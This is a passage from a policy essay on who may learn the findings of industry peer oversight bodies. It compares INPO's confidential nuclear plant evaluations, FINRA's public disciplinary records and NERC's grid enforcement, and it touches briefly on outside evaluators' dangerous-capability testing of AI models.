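# Confidential versus public findings in industry peer oversight

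## What peer reviewers find and who may learn of it

In some industries, firms pay for a body that inspects them. This system, called industry peer oversight, works alongside government regulation and tends to appear where one firm's failure hurts all the others. American utilities founded such a body for nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The premise, Camacho explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), was that a single accident could ruin every nuclear company. The inspectors often do the same job at another firm as the people they inspect, which is why they are called peers.

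A reviewer is a person or body, from inside or outside the industry, that examines a firm and reports on it. A finding is any conclusion about the firm that the reviewer records, from a weakness noted in passing to a proven violation. Three American bodies have made different decisions about who may read the findings.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates how its 22 members operate their plants. The members include every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. INPO can suspend a membership but has no legal power to punish. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the same plants.

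The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms and examines them. FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) puts their number at more than 3,250, with over 625,000 registered representatives. FINRA can fine firms, order them to repay investors and remove wrongdoers from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its work.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and, with six regional bodies, audits the companies that own, operate or use it. NERC can impose penalties, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may approve, modify or send back, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*.

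Membership in INPO is voluntary. Grid companies have no such choice about NERC, whose role Congress wrote into law in 2005. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes this as a novel use of industry self-regulation. The difference matters for disclosure because a firm that dislikes what a voluntary body publishes can leave or never join. Several reactor start-ups are already hesitant about INPO, although none of those Camacho quotes gave publicity as the reason.

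### One fault, five decisions

A review team arrives for a routine visit at Cedar Bend, an invented nuclear plant. One of its members is a maintenance engineer on loan from another utility. On the third day, a technician tells her that the crew adjusts certain relief valves by feel because the setting in the manual never seems to hold. A relief valve lets pressure out of a pipe before the pipe fails. If the valve is set wrong, it can leak or open too soon, and the plant may then lose the safety system that the valve is part of. The engineer checks the records and finds two valves out of range. Her team tells the plant manager that afternoon and the utility's chief executive at the closing meeting. It also lists maintenance as a weakness in its report and takes a point off the plant's overall grade. Cedar Bend resets the valves within a week and rewrites the procedure within two months. On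 the next visit, the reviewers check that the repair has lasted.

The fault is fixed, but the story doesn't settle who else should hear about it. Whoever writes the disclosure rule has five decisions to make.

One question is which findings the rule covers. The visit has produced a technician's remark, two faulty valves, a lower grade and possibly a breach of federal regulations, and a single rule for all of them would be crude. INPO treats the breach separately. By its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, it alerts the utility so that the utility can report the matter to the NRC, and if the utility does not, INPO is responsible for making sure the NRC finds out.

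Disclosure rules can give the reviewed firm, its peers, the government and the public very different access to a finding. A utility receives INPO's full evaluation of its plant, and the public sees none of it. Other utilities receive general lessons but not the plant-specific results, though the utilities' collective insurer gets copies with its members' permission. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) reported that the NRC's inspectors had to read the evaluations at the plant but could not take possession of them or base regulatory action on them.

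When to publish a finding is a separate decision. The public could hear about Cedar Bend's valves on the day the engineer found them, after the repair, or only after a penalty. Early release warns people while the danger remains, but it may also expose the firm before it has had a chance to act. In the electricity industry, the regulator learns before the public does. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), requires NERC to tell FERC promptly about every violation or alleged violation, including self-reported ones, and to name the company. The public normally learns only when the company admits the violation or settles, or when NERC files a notice of penalty, which reports the violation and its penalty to FERC. Another option is conditional release, under which a finding stays confidential unless the firm misses a deadline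 for fixing the problem.

The fourth decision is how much detail to disclose. A minimal disclosure might be that a plant had trouble with its relief valves. A fuller one would include Cedar Bend's name, the valve's model number, the wrong setting and the likely consequences. FERC's staff proposed an intermediate option for cyber-security violations, according to LexBlog, with the violator's name, the standard it broke and the size of the penalty in a public letter and the rest in a nonpublic attachment.

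Finally, someone has to decide what to redact from a report before it goes to a wider audience. A firm that may remove trade secrets will be tempted to remove embarrassing findings too. A reviewer may be careless about real secrets, and an agency may not know enough to tell them from embarrassments. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, INPO marks the documents it considers proprietary and justifies the marking in an affidavit. If the NRC concludes that the law still requires it to disclose plant-specific performance data, it gives INPO as much warning as it can. For the electric grid, FERC makes the final decision and can order the publication of a matter that would otherwise stay nonpublic.

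Findings sent to a federal agency may become public, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request the agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 matters most to reviewers because it lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. The act does not cover the private files of a body like INPO, so a report that an inspector reads at the plant and leaves there is in a different legal position from a copy the agency keeps. Some copies do become public. In its response to one request, the NRC (2020) lists a 39-page evaluation of the Hatch plant in Georgia from 1983 and a 52-page evaluation of Browns Ferry from 1982. Since 2018, FERC has received a growing number of requests for the names of companies that broke cyber-security standards, and in some cases its staff released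 them.

### Four kinds of finding

Arguments about disclosure often go wrong because the two sides have different kinds of finding in mind.

The general evaluation, or rating, is a judgment of how well a firm performs. INPO's teams give each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5, based on standards of excellence that often go beyond federal requirements, so a plant can obey every regulation and still get a poor rating. To catch problems before they affect performance, the teams also give the chief executive comments that INPO itself calls subjective and often intuitive. Such comments aren't meant to be provable at a hearing, and nobody could prove them there. The ratings still affect what a member pays for insurance.

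An event report explains what went wrong in one place so that others can avoid it. The lesson matters more than who was at fault, and other firms need the report at least as much as the firm that had the problem. Even so, industries differ on who receives these reports. FERC and NERC publish their joint inquiries into major grid disturbances, such as those caused by winter storms, while INPO sends its event reports to its members.

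The Cedar Bend story is modeled on a real case. In February 1990 the NRC's staff were drafting a public notice about wrong settings on a type of low-pressure relief valve at three plants, but INPO issued its own report first. The staff judged that the industry had been sufficiently warned and dropped their notice, so the utilities knew of the problem and the public might not. GAO learned of about 12 such cases in two years, a modest share given that the NRC was issuing some 90 notices a year. GAO added that much of the factual information about an event was already public, because plants must report events to the NRC directly. But the public lost the judgment that a problem at one plant might exist at others. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, and later recorded in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that the agency had done so. Under the NRC's 2007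 agreement with INPO, an INPO report can still be one of the NRC's reasons for not issuing a notice, but it cannot be the only one.

A violation is proven when the reviewer has concluded that a named firm broke a written rule and the firm has had the chance to dispute it. NERC must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes a penalty. Its notice of penalty identifies the company and the standard and sets out the facts, the penalty and the record of the proceeding. The company then has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and the penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day. FINRA amended its rule on the release of disciplinary complaints and decisions to give the public greater access, according to its *Regulatory Notice 13-27* (2013). Publishing a violation after this procedure is less likely to be unfair than publishing a hunch about a plant's maintenance culture, but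 it happens much later.

These distinctions complicate any comparison of the three bodies. INPO withholds ratings and event reports, while FINRA publishes sanctions, so the two differ in what they have to disclose as well as in their disclosure rules. The NRC handles violations at nuclear plants itself, and its general policy is to make the documents it issues public. INPO's record is therefore not proof that violations should stay confidential, because INPO does not punish violations.

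Outside reviewers of AI companies typically produce a more unusual kind of finding, a measurement of what a technology can do. The company gives the reviewer, usually a nonprofit evaluator or a government institute, access to a model, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The reviewer sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, scores the results and writes a report. A dangerous-capability finding is the conclusion that the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a major cyber-attack.

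A model can have a dangerous ability even if nobody broke a rule. There may also be no complete fix, because the company can add safeguards or restrict who uses the model, but the ability may remain in the underlying model. A full account of how the testers drew the ability out could serve as instructions for others. Other companies may be close to building a model with the same ability, in which case the finding concerns them and their customers too.

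### What each side claims

One argument for confidentiality is that it protects candor, the willingness of a firm's staff to tell a reviewer about problems the reviewer might not discover alone. The valves at Cedar Bend came to light because the technician was candid. If her remark could turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, she would have good reason to keep quiet, and the plant would learn about its valves when one of them failed. INPO holds that frank conversation with utility staff depends on the assurance that reviewers will use the information "privately and constructively", and it asks its members to avoid bringing its documents into litigation. Confidentiality also helps reviewers to be candid. A reviewer who knows that a low grade will alarm the neighbors and move the share price is likely to raise it a little, but can be blunt if the grade is private.

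Confidentiality also keeps useful information from attackers. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, for instance to someone who would use it to do harm. If a report describing a weak point in a utility's control system is published, it is available to people who would exploit the weakness as well as those who would repair it. For this reason, the federal rule keeps the outcome of a grid violation nonpublic if it relates to a cyber-security incident or if disclosure would endanger the system, unless FERC directs otherwise.

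Advocates of publicity argue that the prospect of a penalty or bad publicity deters faults before any reviewer arrives. A utility that expects the public to read about its relief valves will pay someone to check them in advance, and so will other utilities that no reviewer is due to visit this year. On this view, deterrence prevents some faults, while candor helps with those that already exist.

Customers also have a claim to know what reviewers find. An investor about to hand over her savings can look up a broker in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, and go elsewhere if she dislikes what she sees. If sanctions were confidential, she might learn of a broker's misconduct only after losing money.

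The remaining argument for publicity is that outsiders can hold a firm and its reviewer accountable only if they can learn how both performed and act on it. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from its member companies, whose dues provide most of its budget. INPO may well be as demanding as its admirers believe, but people who live near a plant and cannot read INPO's evaluations cannot tell whether the reviewer is strict or indulgent, or whether the plant fixed the problems INPO found. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh has also defended a plan to reduce federal inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. If that plan goes ahead, the public will depend more heavily on INPO's inspections, whose results it cannot see.

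## Keeping plant evaluations within the industry: INPO in nuclear power

INPO sends a team to each American nuclear plant about every two years, alternating between two types of visit. One is a peer review, usually by 18 to 25 people, under the program of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body whose Atlanta center INPO runs. The other, which INPO has called a continuum site visit since 2021, can be much smaller. INPO says in the NRC's 2026 national report that the basic team has four members: the INPO manager who follows the plant between visits, a specialist in organizational effectiveness, a representative for the exit meeting and one peer from the industry. INPO adjusts the size of the team to the plant's performance.

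INPO has about 375 employees, some of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and it expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The borrowed staff later return to their own companies, which sometimes compete with the ones they inspected. Hundreds of people in the industry therefore know something about another company's faults, although INPO's evaluations are confidential and almost nobody outside the industry learns what they found.

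### From the first observation to the next visit

Before the team arrives, INPO's staff study the plant's operating data and watch its workers at a busy time, such as a refueling shutdown. During the visit, reviewers watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies, observe ordinary work, read records and interview staff. They compare what they learn with written performance objectives in 15 areas.

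At the exit meeting, the utility's chief executive hears the results and the overall rating. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the rating grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each of them a set of indicators for their plants, including a judgment of overall performance. INPO's board then agreed that the chief executive should hear such a judgment privately after every evaluation. INPO later turned the judgment into a number, from 1 for excellent to 5 for a plant whose "margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Plants rated 3 or 4 may have weak daily operations, widespread equipment problems or leaders who don't set high standards.

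The utility answers each criticism in writing, and INPO includes the answers and the promised repairs in its final report. Later teams check whether the repairs worked. Between visits, the plant's assigned INPO manager, who typically covers about six plants, looks for signs of decline. Plant leaders get a summary of INPO's current view twice a quarter. INPO gives the strongest plants only routine attention and the weakest "full monitoring", which includes a recovery plan with help from INPO and other companies.

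Reviewers give their subjective comments, which are blunter than the written evaluation, to the chief executive at the exit meeting. The written evaluation also reaches the plant's managers, the insurer and the NRC's inspectors. In reply to a 1990 letter about a request for INPO's evaluations, the NRC wrote that INPO had no duty to submit its findings to the agency.

Plants do publicize good news. *No new Areas of Concern*, a news item on the website of the Utilities Service Alliance, an industry group, announced that operators at the Susquehanna plant had successfully completed a test in front of INPO's team. A plant has no reason to announce that its operators did badly, so the few results that reach the public are likely to be flattering.

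### The Hatch evaluation of 1981

A few early evaluations in the NRC's archive show outsiders what these reports contain. INPO first evaluated Georgia Power's two-reactor Hatch plant over two weeks in October and November 1981. INPO's *Evaluation of Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (1982) concluded that qualified people were running the plant safely, and praised the company's staffing plans and an upgrade of the control room. Most of the report, though, lists things to improve, each with a recommendation and the company's response.

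Many valves and other components had missing or unreadable labels. Staff had attached notes and drawings to control panels without a system to keep them up to date. Operators needed to respond faster to control-room alarms. Steam and water were leaking near the condenser of one reactor, and water had collected around electrical panels at the cooling-water intake. Technicians sometimes cut the power to equipment without following the required clearance procedure. The retraining program for one group of operators had not run for several months.

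The reviewers also saw several faults that were missing from the plant's maintenance requests. Anyone relying on those records, even a diligent executive at headquarters, would have thought the plant was in better condition than it was.

Georgia Power fixed some problems almost at once. It had removed the stray notes by November 4, the day before the exit meeting, and by November 6 it had instructed the technicians to follow the clearance procedure. Cutting the number of unnecessary alarms would take until 1983, because the company planned to finish that work during refueling shutdowns. INPO asked for a written progress report after six months.

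The Hatch report is good evidence of how INPO worked but weaker evidence that secrecy produced candor. A careful visitor could have found the leaks, the missing labels and the notes without help from the staff. The archived copy, dated March 1982, also has the mark of the NRC's Public Document Room, so INPO may have expected outsiders to read the report. The visit also took place before INPO began giving ratings.

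Even a private report can help more than one plant. After INPO (1981) evaluated the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, promised to apply the recommendations of general significance at its other plants.

### Pressure without publicity

Since INPO can threaten a utility with neither fines nor bad publicity, it relies on other chief executives, the insurer and company boards.

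Joseph Rees interviewed industry executives for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's early years. One described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every utility's latest rating, by name. An executive whose plant had a poor rating had to sit among people whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. The meeting gave the ratings a limited form of publicity, among a few dozen people who understood exactly what they meant.

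Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own collectively, has a more direct financial interest. It covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement power when a plant cannot run, and it reads INPO's evaluations for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable. The insurers that cover the industry's liability to others, such as a plant's neighbors, have much the same interests, because an accident that harmed the neighbors would probably wreck the plant too. But GAO found in 1991 that these insurers did not receive copies of the evaluations.

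If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and, if that fails, with its board of directors. The company may also have to appear before INPO's own board. INPO's last resort is to suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. In 2007, INPO wrote that it had never needed to do this. Perhaps the threat is so serious that no company tests it. But suspension would risk cutting INPO off from the plant that most needed its attention, so a company might doubt that INPO would suspend it.

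The best-known test of these methods, which Rees describes in detail, is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plans inadequate. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a severe letter blaming its corporate culture and top management. The company's chairman and president both left their posts that year.

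The case is stronger evidence that INPO can add to a regulator's pressure than that INPO can replace it. INPO did challenge the senior executives, which a regulator checking compliance with rules might not have done. But its private warnings had failed while the plant was running, and the executives left only after a public federal order had closed it.

American plants improved greatly in INPO's first decades. In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced above 91 percent, and most had no such shutdowns in a year. INPO credits the industry's commitment, with INPO's support, to go beyond regulation. But over the same years the NRC was inspecting the plants, and their owners earned more when the reactors kept running. The figures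 therefore can't show how much the private pressure contributed, or whether publishing the evaluations would have slowed the improvement.

### INPO's case for secrecy

INPO lists confidentiality among six features that make its system effective. In its account for the NRC's 2026 report, INPO calls confidentiality essential to maintaining "an environment that allows for critical peer reviews leading to self-improvement". INPO adds that misuse of its reports by outsiders would damage its ability "to candidly identify needed improvements".

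In 1991, INPO officials told GAO that disclosing plant evaluations would reduce "the openness and candor of utilities and individuals being evaluated". They predicted that a utility that had to answer to the public would become "defensive to protect its financial viability and public credibility", and might settle for meeting the legal requirements instead of trying to exceed them. They also thought it counterproductive to publish a list of shortcomings measured against a standard of excellence, and said that publication would push INPO into the role of a regulator.

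The argument that publication would lead companies to settle for the legal minimum is separate from the argument about candor, and may be stronger. Even if every technician kept talking freely after INPO began to publish, chief executives would still have a reason to want easier standards, because demanding ones produce many unfavorable findings. They could also push for easier standards effectively, since they sit on INPO's board and their companies help write the standards. Companies may tolerate a very high standard only while outsiders can't see how far short of it they fall.

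The worry that the public would misread the reports is less persuasive. INPO explained in the Hatch evaluation, in a few sentences most readers could follow, that it was comparing the plant with the best in the industry and had left out good practices that were already common.

INPO has an interest in the answer, and GAO recorded its argument without testing it. Even if INPO is right, its argument does not justify everything it withholds. A yearly count of plants at each rating would not expose any technician or company. In 2007, INPO wrote that the number of plants in the top two categories had stayed about the same while its standards rose. In the 2026 report, it wrote that the number in the lower categories had "substantially declined". INPO gave no figures for either statement. If it published them, outsiders could at least compare the trend with the government's record.

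### What the public can read instead

People who live near Hatch can still learn a good deal about it, because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports and the event reports that plants must file. In the 1980s the agency also graded plants' performance. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1983) gave Georgia Power the agency's judgment of its reactors, after a meeting with the company's senior staff in Atlanta. The NRC's archive now holds that assessment and some of INPO's evaluations of Hatch from the same period.

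The NRC now sorts its inspection findings by color, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red, and publishes even the green ones. The NRC's *Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (2013) reports two findings of very low safety significance from an inspection that ended in December 2012. Companies can object to findings. In a letter to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama about another minor violation, the NRC gave the owner 30 days to deny the violation and said the letter would be open to the public.

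More serious findings can make the news. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama nuclear plant review results in violation* (2012) reported a white finding for all three reactors at Browns Ferry because workers could not adequately carry out new procedures for shutting the plant down safely. The NRC concluded that the workers had not had enough training and announced that it would increase its oversight. If INPO's reviewers had found the same weakness, the public would have heard about it only if the matter also had to go to the NRC.

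The NRC's public record makes INPO's secrecy much easier to defend, but it does not replace INPO's judgments of how good a plant's leaders are and whether its performance is likely to slip in the next six months. A plant could have nothing worse than green findings from the NRC and a mediocre rating from INPO, and its neighbors would know only about the green findings. The NRC's oversight program also uses operating data that INPO collects, so the two bodies are not wholly separate sources of information. Sharing the data saves plants from reporting everything twice, but errors in it could mislead both reviewers.

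### How the NRC used INPO's work

Two members of Congress asked GAO in 1990 whether the NRC was treating INPO as a substitute for its own inspectors. GAO found no evidence that it was, but the NRC had relied on INPO in the past. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. The next year it decided to cut these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations.

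NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than their own team inspections, so the decision may not have reduced safety much. The agency also kept up its thousands of routine inspections. But the NRC generally published its work and INPO did not, so the public had less information. The NRC later replaced its remaining team inspections with inspections of hardware, for a different reason. One of its teams had examined the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, but the agency, which had focused on management, was not alerted to a series of equipment failures that followed.

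The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire raised the opposite concern, that the NRC was paying INPO too little attention. In 1990, a House subcommittee complained that the agency had allowed Seabrook to run at full power without first reviewing certain INPO reports about its safety. The NRC answered that utilities had to report serious problems to it anyway. That August, it nevertheless told the inspectors stationed at each plant to read INPO's evaluations promptly and compare them with the NRC's own results. When GAO asked NRC staff for a safety concern the agency had followed up because an inspector read one of these reports, they could not name any. They said the inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. That may well be true, but the lack of examples could also mean that inspectors treated the reading as a formality.

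Critical Mass, a project of the consumer group Public Citizen, compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants to find out what the NRC was missing. The project had also sued the NRC for access to INPO's reports. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas INPO evaluated. It accused the agency of shielding the industry's self-criticism from public scrutiny.

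NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors already knew about any significant safety problems, which would partly answer Public Citizen's comparison. INPO's higher standards also account for some of the gap. At Hatch, for instance, INPO wanted all shift foremen to take a course in supervision and leadership, but a federal inspector might have had no rule that required it. An issue missing from the NRC's assessments therefore did not necessarily affect safety, and someone would have to review the issues one by one to find out which did. But if Public Citizen's comparison was accurate, people who read only the NRC's assessments did not know about weaknesses that the industry's own reviewers thought worth correcting.

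Other critics doubted that the NRC was willing to act on what it found. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), published by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. It also cited a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors described being discouraged from finding violations. A critic selected this evidence, and it is decades old, but it matters here because the best defense of INPO's secrecy is that the NRC inspects the same plants in public, and that defense depends on how good the NRC's inspections are.

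### When the arrangement works and how it fails

Keeping evaluations within the industry suits a field with few companies that have a strong reason to care about one another's mistakes. The chief executives of INPO's 22 members can meet in one room and remember which company was rated badly. FINRA could not rely on this kind of peer pressure among more than 3,000 brokerage firms, most of which would lose little if a distant competitor cheated its customers. INPO also benefits from an insurer that can charge a badly run plant more. Above all, the arrangement needs a regulator that carries out its own inspections, publishes the results and can close a plant without waiting for INPO, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

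Peach Bottom also shows the most obvious way private oversight can fail. A company can hear the same criticism for years and do too little about it. A conditional release rule would target this kind of company.

Sometimes INPO, the private reviewer, and the NRC, the public one, both fail to prevent a problem. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. By then INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades, and the NRC had already changed its inspections once after trouble at the same plant. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry. In response, it issued recommendations that every American nuclear plant carried out.

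If reviewers gradually became easier on their colleagues, the change would be harder to notice, because ratings would hold steady or improve and the chief executives would be satisfied. The NRC might even inspect less because of the good ratings, which would weaken the best independent check on the ratings.

Outsiders can still look for warning signs in the public record, such as repeated NRC findings on subjects that INPO is supposed to have covered. One such subject is training, which INPO evaluates for an accrediting board on which utility representatives hold at most two of the five seats. The white finding at Browns Ferry concerned training. It proves little on its own, because the procedures were new, but similar findings at several plants would suggest that INPO's evaluators and the board were missing problems.

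Unplanned shutdowns are another useful measure, because plants must report them to the NRC. In the NRC's 2026 report, INPO admits that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. It also says the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from the 2021 level. It is reassuring that INPO reports this itself. It would be more worrying if shutdowns kept rising while INPO still described record performance.

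A fall in the number of NRC findings is harder to interpret because it could mean that the plants have become safer or that the NRC is inspecting them less often. An outsider would need to check how many hours its inspectors spent at the plants before concluding that safety had improved.

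## Publishing sanctions by name: FINRA in brokerage

FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions against brokerage firms and brokers by name, and anyone can read them online. This gives it a reputation for openness that INPO has never had. But FINRA keeps its examiners' reports on individual firms confidential, much as INPO does with its evaluations. The public sees only the cases that end in a settlement or formal charges.

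### How a case becomes public

Suppose examiners on a routine visit review the accounts of Larkfield Securities, an invented firm. They find that one broker has traded a retired customer's shares so often that his commissions have taken most of her gains, and that his supervisor approved the trades without looking at them. They also find that the firm has been filing a routine form a few days late.

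FINRA tells Larkfield about both problems but does not tell the public. Other firms may learn something from the visit through FINRA's annual oversight report, which describes common faults and good practices without naming the firms where examiners found them. The public can read that report too, but a Larkfield customer could not tell from it that any of the findings concerned her broker.

FINRA will probably never publicly name Larkfield for filing the form late. It can let a firm fix a problem quickly under its Rapid Remediation program, or send a Cautionary Action Letter, an informal warning that it may hold against the firm later. It can also fine a firm up to $2,500 under a plan for minor violations. FINRA noted in 2013 that its publicity rule does not apply to the letters that settle these minor-violation cases.

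The trading is serious enough for the examiners to refer it to FINRA's Enforcement Department. Eckert and Paredes (2026), a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, reviewed the department at FINRA's invitation. They report in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* that the department's staff now offer the firm an introductory meeting and update it at least every 90 days while they collect documents and testimony. If the staff expect to bring charges, they send the firm a Wells notice describing the likely charges and give it 30 days to respond. None of this is public, and it can take years. Eckert and Paredes were concerned about old cases and recommended a time limit for bringing them, generally five years.

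Most firms settle. To settle, Larkfield would sign a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, accepting a penalty and giving up its right to a hearing, usually without admitting or denying the findings. A FINRA office independent of Enforcement must approve the letter before FINRA publishes it. Larkfield's customers can then read for the first time about trades that may be several years old.

If Larkfield refuses to settle, FINRA publishes its complaint when the formal case begins, before anyone has ruled on the charges. A hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body whose members mostly come from outside the industry, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The accusation stays public throughout. Even a firm that thinks it is innocent therefore has a reason to settle, since it avoids a long period of public accusation and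 can negotiate the wording of what FINRA publishes.

### Keeping enforcement out of examinations

Eckert and Paredes recommended that enforcement staff generally stay out of meetings with firms during examinations. They found that when enforcement lawyers attend, a firm may hire outside counsel and treat an ordinary examination as the start of a disciplinary case, which makes an informal solution harder to reach. INPO's officials had a similar worry about publication.

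This evidence is testimony, and some of it comes from interested parties. Eckert and Paredes held dozens of meetings with FINRA's staff, member firms, investor advocates and others, and they say their recommendations rest on personal judgment, not data. Firms would naturally prefer less involvement from enforcement lawyers. They are also guarded because of the prospect of discipline as a whole, including fines and suspensions, so nobody can tell from this evidence how much of their guardedness comes from publicity.

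FINRA can tolerate a greater loss of candor than INPO can, because its Rule 8210 lets it demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. But that power helps little when examiners don't know what to ask. At Cedar Bend, for example, an inspector who could compel every worker to testify would still have needed a reason to ask about the relief valves.

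### What Rule 8313 requires

Rule 8313 requires FINRA to publish every disciplinary complaint and decision it issues, including settlements, with names in nearly all cases. FINRA must also publish its temporary orders to stop harmful conduct and its suspensions for unpaid fines. The rule also covers some people who need an exception from FINRA to work in the business because of something in their past, such as a court injunction. FINRA used to publish the conduct and the safeguards in these cases without naming the person, so investors reading about a broker who needed special supervision might not know that the broker was their own.

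FINRA must attach a warning to every complaint it releases, stating that the complaint only opens a formal proceeding and that FINRA has made no findings on the allegations. While a decision is still open to appeal, FINRA must warn readers that it or the SEC may change the result. If FINRA withdraws a complaint or a panel dismisses it, the complaint stays in the database with the order that ended the case.

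The exceptions mostly protect people other than the accused. FINRA may redact customers' identities and details that raise significant concerns about identity theft, safety or privacy, unless investors' need for the information outweighs those concerns. It normally removes names from decisions on membership appeals, because applicants must submit business plans and are often rejected for lack of capacity rather than misconduct. The broadest exception lets FINRA withhold any document in extraordinary circumstances, if its release would "violate fundamental notions of fairness or work an injustice".

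The rule took this form on December 16, 2013. Until then, FINRA generally published a decision by name only if it suspended, expelled or barred someone, imposed monetary sanctions of at least $10,000, or involved a rule on a designated list. It published a complaint only if the charges involved a listed rule. A firm that paid $9,000 for breaking an unlisted rule could therefore stay out of the disciplinary database, although BrokerCheck might well include a summary of the case, and anyone who already knew of it could ask for the decision.

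FINRA has shown no sign of reversing the change. FINRA's *Notices* lists its 2026 regulatory notices up to November 30, and none of the titles are about Rule 8313 or BrokerCheck.

### The arguments over the 2013 change

FINRA argued that detailed publicity deters misconduct and lets investors check a broker's history before doing business. It also wanted to match the SEC, which publishes its enforcement actions whatever the penalty. Another argument was that compliance officers learn what the rule demands in practice by reading exactly how a competitor failed to supervise a broker, which a list of names and fines would not show them.

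The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 8313* (2013) summarizes five comment letters, all broadly in favor of the change. The disputes were about the rule's exceptions and its treatment of charges that were never proven.

In *PIABA Comment Letter, Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 8313*, Doss (2013) wrote on behalf of lawyers who represent investors and opposed letting FINRA withhold a case on grounds of fairness. Doss argued that publicity deters less if FINRA can waive it out of sympathy for the firm it has just punished, and that redaction could protect any third party. Another lawyer suggested that FINRA at least disclose the type of document it was withholding, its date and the reason. This would have been a simple way for outsiders to see how often FINRA used the power and for whom. The SEC approved the rule without this condition. It noted that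 FINRA had held the authority since the 1990s and said it trusted FINRA to keep using that authority appropriately.

The Financial Services Institute, an industry group, objected that posting dismissed complaints draws attention to charges that failed on their merits and harms the people who faced them. FINRA replied that readers would see the dismissal too, that BrokerCheck already showed such complaints, and that the SEC did not remove its own. This addresses the concern that readers would be misinformed but not the concern about harm, because a reader may well remember ten pages of allegations better than the short order that dismissed them. InvestmentNews supported the new rule in its editorial *Finra rule change increases transparency*, but conceded that an accusation can do more damage than a later exoneration can repair, and asked FINRA to give both the same prominence.

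The claim about deterrence was the most ambitious and had the least support. Neither FINRA's notice nor Doss's letter cites any evidence that brokers behave better when FINRA publishes more about those it has punished.

### Two public databases

FINRA's disciplinary database opened in May 2011 and goes back to early 2005. It contains the documents themselves, which users can search by name, date or words in the text, so a lawyer can find every case about a particular product or firm. Eckert and Paredes still want FINRA to make the database easier to search and to supply the documents to commercial legal research services.

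FINRA's BrokerCheck summarizes the history of each broker and firm for ordinary investors. Its information comes from the industry's central licensing records, which firms, brokers and regulators update on standard forms. It therefore includes matters that FINRA may never have investigated, such as a customer's claim for compensation or an employer's stated reason for dismissing someone. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend the Codes* (2020), a broker's record stays available for ten years after the broker leaves the industry, or permanently if there was disciplinary action.

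People who argue about fairness often confuse customer complaints with disciplinary complaints. InvestmentNews warned that an unsophisticated investor may misjudge her appetite for risk and then blame the broker. That is a good reason to read customers' claims on BrokerCheck with care, but it is a weaker objection to publishing charges under Rule 8313, because FINRA's staff have investigated those charges and a separate office has authorized them.

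### What researchers learned from the records

Since the records are public, economists can study misconduct across a whole profession, which nobody outside the nuclear industry could do with INPO's ratings. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru assembled the BrokerCheck histories of about 1.2 million people who worked in the industry between 2005 and 2015. They counted only disclosures that pointed to wrongdoing, such as a customer dispute that ended in a payment, a final regulatory sanction or a dismissal after allegations, and left out complaints that were pending or had failed.

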